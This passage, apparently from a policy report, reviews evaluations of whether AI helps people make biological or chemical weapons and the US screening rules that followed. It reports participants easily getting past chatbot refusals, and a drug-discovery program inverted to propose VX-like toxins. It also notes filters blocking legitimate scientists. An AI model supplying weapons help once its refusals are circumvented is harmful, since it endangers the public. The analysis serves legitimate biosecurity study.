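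How much the paper could help others make such a virus depends on tacit knowledge. Evans's laboratory had worked on this family of viruses for many years, so its success doesn't show that a beginner could follow the paper. A reader with similar training might save a good deal of time, though nobody measured how much. The team might have restricted the details to vetted readers, but the system for doing so, which NSABB had called essential in 2012, still did not exist.

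Officials already knew of the work, because Evans had described it to WHO advisers in 2016 and newspapers had reported it in 2017. The work led to no new American rule in 2018. White House guidance from January 2017 had raised the possibility of overseeing all relevant research, whoever funded it, but Epstein points out that this would require new regulations or a new law, and neither would have applied to a Canadian university.

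## First AI demonstrations and the United States government, 2019–2024

The horsepox team had no system for sharing the details of its work with vetted readers only. An AI company has an easier choice, because it can publish a paper about a model while keeping the model on its own computers, or release a weaker version first. The American company OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and so can write new text. GPT-2 and the chatbots of 2023 are long obsolete, and the results of testing them apply only to models of that time.

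### Rebuilding GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the model could usually write a coherent page on a familiar subject within a few attempts. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and send spam. OpenAI therefore released a version with less than a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

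Meanwhile, OpenAI let four academic institutions study the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarises the agreement, which required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. Partners also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. The cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA in the 1980s had been free to ignore its advice.

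In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it. They had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the published code of a similar model and collected their own web pages to train it. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because many others could copy it too, and that people needed such models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also copied GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

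OpenAI had never expected to keep the model secret for long, and the Brown students showed that it could not. In its February announcement, the company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and said that delaying the release would give others time to discuss the consequences. Replication probably made OpenAI more willing to release the rest. In May it listed the likelihood of replication among its reasons for releasing a larger version, and by November it had concluded that withholding the model would not stop a motivated person. But it had planned a gradual release before the students published anything, and it had found little sign of misuse.

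OpenAI had watched online forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to press coverage of the first announcement and found that they had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI's own warning had created a mild attention hazard.

OpenAI's staff discussed GPT-2 with Congress, but the company still decided whether to release it. The students' collection of web pages outlasted their model, and in 2023 people were still downloading the collection nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

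### Toxic molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, used AI to look for new medicines. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to give a conference talk on how someone might misuse such software. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleague Fabio Urbina decided to investigate the question.

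"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" (2022) described an experiment by researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Their program normally steered away from molecules that it predicted would be toxic, and they changed it to favour them. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the threshold the researchers had set. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the program rated as more toxic than those. The researchers had trained it on a public database, and it was similar to software that anyone could download.

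The molecules existed only as predictions, and anyone who wanted to use one would first have to work out how to make it. Even so, this outsider demonstration was unusual because it most surprised the people who carried it out. They wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", although they had already used their methods to study neurotoxins.

Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 but showed the details of their approach only to the reviewers. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. This was tiered access on a very small scale, and it was easier to arrange than for the bird flu papers because no health official needed the missing details.

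Ekins says the paper drew interest in March 2022 from the White House science office and the National Security Council, followed by invitations from the Defense Department's threat reduction agency and the organisation that enforces the treaty against chemical weapons. The FBI also telephoned, and he gave a talk to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He lists no new rules, though he proposed several himself, including waiting lists for access to such software. He also wondered whether he and his colleagues should have done the work at all.

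### One hour at MIT

In 2023, an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future" had students without scientific training investigate whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. The students worked for an hour in three groups of three or four, each group sharing one computer (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). They could use several chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which limited them to 25 questions.

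The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, explained in general terms how scientists make such viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed to published laboratory instructions. They also suggested ways to obtain materials and expert help. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer two of the groups, which easily got past the refusals, and never refused the third. The paper concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

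In the same paper, Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who ran the study, and his co-authors conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a beginner through the whole process. They called the study a "qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated trials. They withheld little apart from the full conversations, judging publication a tolerable risk because the three viruses that a non-scientist might obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released. The fourth, smallpox, certainly would cause one, but they considered it out of a non-scientist's reach. They wanted independent experts to test large models before release, developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and all DNA companies to screen their orders.

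Critics objected mainly that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. The chatbots had drawn on public papers and company websites, and students with a search engine might have found the same material in one hour or needed three. Without such a group, nobody could tell how much the chatbots had helped. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which made the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. The exercise is better evidence about safeguards, because it could show that the chatbots' refusals were weak without a comparison group.

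It most clearly influenced other researchers. RAND cited it as one of the warnings that RAND set out to test, and OpenAI used it as an example of research that showed what information a chatbot would reveal without showing how much this added to what people could already find.

### Casagrande's test tubes

In early 2023, Rocco Casagrande took a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a White House briefing. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, ran the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Hiebert's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (2025) identifies the chatbot as Anthropic's Claude.

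Casagrande was less of an outsider than the MIT students. Anthropic had hired his company to test its models, and his staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and long experience in biosecurity. But he had to come from outside the government, because the companies then knew far more about the models than officials did.

Casagrande (2023) described the testing to senators that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*. His team, which began in February 2023, wrote several dozen questions covering each stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers can vary. The models answered almost every question correctly at least once, and some nearly every time. The team also asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times using models that imitated versions from several months or a year earlier. These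 models did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that errors would soon become rarer and that the next year's models might be able to help an attacker. He did not publish the questions or answers.

The test tubes made the briefing memorable, but they were weaker evidence than Casagrande's tests. Hiebert writes that the stunt confirmed that "anyone with an internet connection" could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. But a biochemist had chosen the ingredients with a chatbot's help, and nobody had assembled them, the step that requires tacit knowledge. Casagrande was more careful. He said that his tests did not show whether the information was enough by itself, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library, and no sufficiently large comparison existed.

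### RAND's planning teams

RAND ran a small comparison of this kind in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack on paper. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams had the internet and a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work no more than 80 hours. Nobody used classified information.

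In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had four biology experts and four security experts score the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then multiplied the biology and security scores and took the square root, which penalises a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, less than the 3 given to a plan that scores 3 on both.

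The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.22 points or more about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The results from three extra teams suggested that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two of the teams had a chatbot but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans. The third team, which was skilled at getting around chatbots' restrictions, scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of scientific papers. Only four of the experts judged its plan, which did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

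Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of that summer's chatbots, but their sample was too small to support so broad a conclusion. It could detect only a difference of about one point, so the study would probably have missed a half-point improvement in plans made with chatbots. Detecting a difference of 0.22 points would have taken ten times as many teams.

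Casagrande, whose company worked with RAND on the study, had told the senators that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", though he called the finding preliminary. In the published results, those teams scored 0.31 points higher on that side, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), which Casagrande co-wrote, reports a larger experiment. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group only the internet and the other half GPT-4 as well. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which half they came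 from.

| Study | Who took part | Comparison | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Three groups of 3–4 non-scientists, one hour | None | Not measured |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 main teams of three, seven weeks | Internet only | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people, up to five hours | Internet only | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10 |

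The gains did not pass OpenAI's test for statistical significance, and the company called them "at most a mild uplift". The experts' larger gain doesn't show that chatbots help experts more than beginners, because OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

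OpenAI kept the number of participants down partly so that fewer people would learn dangerous material, but this meant the study could detect only larger effects. It checked participants for criminal records and gave each task a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. To limit information hazards, it published neither the tasks nor the full marking scheme.

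### Size, statistics and paper plans

The biggest dispute over OpenAI's study concerned a statistical correction. The company compared the two halves on five measures, for five tasks and two groups of people, making 50 comparisons. With the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three of them would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 were useless. OpenAI therefore required stronger evidence for each comparison, and none met the standard. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy, taken alone, would have been significant.

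Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported critics' objection that the correction was inappropriate. The critics had a good point, because the correction guards against false alarms, and someone testing a model for danger should worry more about missing a real effect, as OpenAI's own discussion accepted. But a researcher who ignores the correction after seeing the data can choose whichever measure gives the answer she wants. Choosing total accuracy as the main measure before the experiment would have avoided the problem.

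Walsh also criticised OpenAI's scoring, which gave a participant who missed an early step in a task no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. Someone who had made one mistake could therefore get a similar mark to someone who knew almost nothing. RAND did not name its chatbots, which made its result hard to compare with others. Walsh's complaint that OpenAI had tested only one scenario was less fair, since OpenAI's five tasks concerned different agents.

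Both studies measured what people could write down, not what they could do in a laboratory. OpenAI found that detailed instructions were already easy to find online. Since bioterrorism was nonetheless rare, it suspected that the main obstacles were skills and access to laboratories. If so, even a large improvement in written plans might add little danger, though a small one might matter more if a chatbot could also supply some of the practical skill.

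OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring result about its own product, a problem Walsh noted with company-funded research in general. But Casagrande's part in both studies makes it hard to argue that their designers meant to dismiss the danger. His staff also wrote OpenAI's tasks and provided two of RAND's eight judges, so the studies were less independent of each other, and of the original warning, than they appear. They also dated quickly, as another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), concluded that newer models could already guide motivated users. Later trials tested beginners in laboratories.

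### The executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to Mouton and colleagues, it required companies to test their most advanced systems for the ability to help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government, though not to the public. The order gave officials information about models but no power to stop a release. It also told the White House science office to write rules on screening orders for DNA.

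The order does not cite any demonstration, so the case for their influence rests on timing and access to officials. Of the three AI demonstrations on weapons, Casagrande's is the most likely to have affected the order, because he had briefed White House officials months earlier on the same danger that the order singled out. Congress had also heard about the danger in July 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his company's work with biosecurity experts to a Senate subcommittee. The MIT paper recommended testing models before release, four months ahead of the order, but companies were already paying for such tests. Urbina and Ekins had caught the White House's attention in 2022, but their software designed chemicals and was not a chatbot.

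Other pressures were stronger than Casagrande's briefing, and Biden would very probably have signed an order on AI without it. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made AI a major political subject, and seven leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models, including for biological risks. The order also covered privacy, jobs, discrimination and much else. The briefing may have helped give biology its prominence in the order, but Casagrande was working for one of the companies, which were themselves telling the government about the danger.

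The controlled studies can't have persuaded Biden to sign the order, because RAND and OpenAI published their final reports three months later. The government kept the order's requirements in place, although the findings might have been used to argue for loosening them. RAND recommended continued testing because its finding covered only the models available in one summer. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

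### The screening framework of April 2024

The White House science office issued its framework for synthesis screening on 29 April 2024, six months after the order. Federally funded life science researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders and reported suspicious ones. Like the bird flu policies, the framework relied on the government's control over research money, so customers without federal money could still buy from companies that didn't screen.

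A chatbot that explains how to make a virus is dangerous only to the extent that its user can get the materials and do the work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA therefore offered protection whether or not chatbots helped much, just as guarding plutonium was useful whether or not a student's bomb design would work. This may be why the 2023 executive order on AI included screening, although its text doesn't give that argument in full.

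The change had also been under way for years. The Department of Health and Human Services had started revising its voluntary 2010 screening guidance in 2020, before any public chatbot could discuss virology, and published the revision in October 2023, shortly before the order. Soice and colleagues wrote that the need for universal screening had been well known since 2006, the year of *The Guardian*'s smallpox order, but that many companies still did not screen. Researchers who placed test orders with the FBI's approval also found that screening was weak.

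Esvelt had campaigned for better screening before the MIT exercise, which gave him a new argument for it. He was also affiliated with SecureDNA, a foundation that provides screening technology. Together, the AI demonstrations probably gave officials a new argument for screening too. The 2023 order set a deadline and made screening a condition of funding, which years of voluntary guidance had not done. The framework is therefore a more convincing example of AI demonstrations speeding up a policy than the testing requirements are, although the demonstrations' effect cannot be separated from that of the general alarm about AI in 2023.

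## Measured AI help for novices and the policy response, 2025–2026

The RAND and OpenAI studies had compared what people could write with and without a chatbot. In 2025 researchers began to make the same comparison for beginners' work in a laboratory. The largest of these trials found no significant gain from AI, while a study of written and computer tasks, published in the same month, found a large one. By then AI companies had tightened their protections, and the American government had withdrawn one set of rules and promised another.

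### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares a group that has AI and the internet with a similar group that has only the internet. The organisers assign people at random, because the most experienced might all choose AI if they could pick their own group. If the groups are large, random assignment spreads talent and experience fairly evenly between them.

The organisers also choose the main outcome beforehand and usually register it publicly, which avoids the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's 2024 study.

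Because a trial includes only a sample of people, researchers report a range around their estimate, usually a 95 percent interval. Roughly speaking, it contains the effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose people with AI succeed 1.5 times as often as people without it, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 2.8. The data are then consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate, nearly tripling it, or making no difference (a ratio of 1). Researchers call such a result "not statistically significant", but it doesn't show that AI is useless, which would require a narrow interval close to 1.

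### A test for virologists

Much of the alarm in 2025 came from a test that AI models took on their own. The Virology Capabilities Test, released that spring, asks about practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. The questions were not published.

Virologists scored 22.1 percent and the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts on questions from their own specialties.

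The test could not measure uplift because nobody in it used AI. It mattered because, as METR explains, companies had helped rule out danger by citing biology tests on which their models did worse than experts. Once the models did better than the experts, test scores could no longer help rule out danger, and somebody had to find out what people could do with the models' help.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

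The Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran one of the earliest hands-on laboratory trials, an official test like the Nth Country Experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine three-day exercise, getting harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five had only the internet.

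On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who had no AI. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Those who failed then tried again, which brought the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Staff helped people in both groups who got stuck.

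The staff's observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could talk and accept video input kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how and where AI helps instead of on statistical significance. That advice suits a trial of ten people, but officials deciding how strictly to regulate also need to know how much AI helps, and measuring that takes a bigger trial.

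### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a bigger trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLM stands for large language model). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

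The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher and no written instructions. Their five tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus was harmless. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

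The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

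The interval is so wide because few participants finished. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent. The lack of a significant gain is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

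The AI group made more partial progress. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that staff tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the registered outcome, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a beginner's chances.

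Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it. Unlike most demonstrations since 1945, which had surprised people by making something look easier, this one made it look harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged once they learned the results and saw each other's predictions. They thought human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold gain.

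### Written answers

The other large study of February 2026 came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that employs the lead author of the Virology Capabilities Test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of written and computer problems, some of which took up to 13 hours.

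AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly 3.4-fold increase and much larger than anything Active Site found. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while the experts scored 22.2 percent.

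The design was looser than Active Site's. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds worked either with AI or without it, while the other ten alternated between the two. AI did not help on one long virology problem, probably because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left the models little to find.

The study's most quoted finding, as worded in its summary, is that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. The detailed results support a weaker claim, that these participants gave no sign of difficulty in their written comments. Only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with much stricter protections, so the finding is weak evidence of how well those protections worked.

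| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees | Three-day exercise with bacteria, first attempt | 3 of 5 finished | 1 of 5 finished |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer problems | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |

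### Why the results differ

A novice can do well on a written test by submitting the model's answer. In the Scale AI study, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, and novices who deferred to them more did better. In the lab, the model's answer is not enough, because the participant still has to do the work and notice when it is going wrong.

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought protected the secrets of bomb design. The Active Site results support this only in part. More than half of the group without AI learned to keep cells alive, a task the organisers had expected to need a mentor. Participants had far more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more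 likely to ask for the right ones.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 made correct recommendations where the earlier ones had failed. Bad advice is a less lasting obstacle than poor manual skill, because companies improve their models every few months.

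The participants also made poor use of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, which might have helped a model spot a problem. The group's belief that AI was helping them declined over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Most virology tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language, and a beginner may not know enough to ask such questions or recognise a bad answer.

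The tests may overstate what the models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. It explained in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that older tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that come up in ordinary lab work.

### Trained people and newer models

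All three trials studied beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on an online forum, objects that AI help for experts matters more and will come first. A trained biologist can tell good advice from bad and already has the manual skill, so AI may supply the one thing she lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields, and that a model can do more when software lets it plan its work and use other tools.

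Some evidence from 2026 fits this objection. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates who planned a biological attack on paper scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference in a group of 33, although no plan was fully workable. No one has yet published a trial of experts in the lab. According to METR, such trials would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

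How much inexperience protects against misuse is also disputed. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so lack of experience is a poor basis for security. They work at SecureBio, which wants stronger controls, but have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Active Site's figures are the best evidence against this view so far, since about 94 percent of its beginners failed after eight weeks in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked. A real attacker would also need to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together, but might have more time, more money and a newer AI model.

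Newer models can make any trial's results out of date. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four major models during that time. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests can be trusted. This would work for models that a company can later restrict, but not for models whose files anyone can download and keep.

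The most recent published trial shows how much the comparison group matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the AI model Beam shortly before its release in November 2026. Novices using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, on paper only. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Neither group relied on the internet alone, because the developers wanted to know how much risk Beam added to what was already available. That comparison is reasonable for one company, but if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each can find only a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing.

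### Company thresholds

Several AI companies have promised to apply stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's threshold is roughly the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established that it had.

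Anthropic's trials were part of the reason it strengthened its biological protections. People planning how to acquire a biological weapon did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues note that such company trials had only about eight to ten participants, who produced plans on paper. In July 2025, OpenAI applied stronger biological protections to its new product ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic, it said it had no definitive evidence that its system could help beginners cause serious biological harm.

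Active Site's result, published nine months after Anthropic's decision, could suggest that the companies had been too cautious. METR argues that they should act before a trial finds a danger, because the filters that block dangerous requests take months to build and test. The drawback of acting early is that filters sometimes block legitimate scientists' requests. A company can relax an unnecessary filter but cannot withdraw help it has already given, so the case for acting early is strong as long as companies do loosen filters that block too much.

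The protections are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, and said it had blocked them. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that no law had required it to do so. These users were scientists, a group the largest trials had not studied.

### Washington's replacement rules

After revoking the 2023 executive order on AI, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research on 5 May 2025. He told officials to stop funding dangerous experiments that enhance pathogens, and gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

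The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. The replacement framework did not appear that summer. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government issued its policy on risky experiments a year later. The policy bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments but allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". If a researcher plans to make what the computer has designed, the policy applies in full. A group of officials will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

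On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued its new DNA screening policy. Anyone who receives federal life science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, 2026). The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

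A certified supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The policy would cover an order as short as the 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA that *The Guardian* bought in 2006. It also covers machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, which must not run a job until an approved screener has cleared it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

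### What the policymakers cited

The trials cannot have caused the government's plans, because the May 2025 order and the AI Action Plan both came out before the February 2026 results. The order grew mainly out of the long argument over risky virus research, which the dispute about the origin of COVID-19 had revived. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening as a series of reactions by companies and officials that began with the synthetic poliovirus of 2002. On that account, an outsider demonstration did contribute to the policy, but it happened 24 years before the trial results.

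Newer demonstrations appear in the documents that pressed for action. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and company leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, called on Congress to make screening mandatory. Their open letter, which the magazine GEN reprinted as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), states that AI systems now outperform virologists on technical questions in the virologists' own fields, as the Virology Capabilities Test had found. The signatories also called the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI.

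On 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to the White House science adviser to ask why the framework was more than 300 days overdue. His letter cited the 2022 experiment by Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues, in which a drug-discovery program proposed toxic molecules, and a 2025 paper on protecting DNA screening against AI tools that design proteins. The new policy followed less than five months later, but officials had been under orders to write it since May 2025, so Ossoff and the open letter could at most have hurried them.

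*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind screening to agreement between the parties on national security, support from DNA companies, and biosecurity incidents. Companies that screen have a reason to support a rule for everyone, because they pay for screening and compete against firms that don't.

### Buyers without federal money

Like the 2024 framework, the November policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to seek certification. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress.

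Bills in both houses would extend screening to the whole market. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the Senate bill, S. 3741, with the House bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on 31 August 2026 and was still in committee that autumn. The combined bill would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year that apply no matter who pays for the DNA. Neither bill had become law by early December. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

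Some states have regulated AI models instead of DNA. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Neither law requires a developer to run a trial or to keep a dangerous model off the market.

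The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess whether those models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code lists human uplift studies as one way to do this, though companies can choose other methods. No American federal rule gives these studies a similar role.

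Hopkins also describes steps towards DNA screening in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects American rules to have effects beyond their legal scope. A foreign supplier selling to American universities will have to meet the American standard, and may find it simplest to screen every order. That would give some protection in countries with no screening law, but not from suppliers that do no business with American researchers.

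## Deciding what to publish, 2025–2026

The Virology Capabilities Test reported its scores in 2025 but withheld the questions. Anyone who demonstrates a dangerous capability must similarly decide how much to disclose, and to whom. This decision became more urgent in 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in widely used software and in the encryption that protects the internet, and had to warn people without showing attackers where to look.

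### Five options

| Option | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can check the result and repair what it affects | Attackers learn the method too |
| Publish only the conclusion | People know they should act | Readers cannot check it, and rivals learn that there is something to find |
| Brief officials privately | Officials can act before attackers hear of it | Officials can ignore it, and nobody outside will know |
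| Use tiered access | Vetted experts can check the work and build defences | Somebody must choose the experts and take the blame for a leak |
| Stay silent | Attackers get no hint | Defenders get none either |

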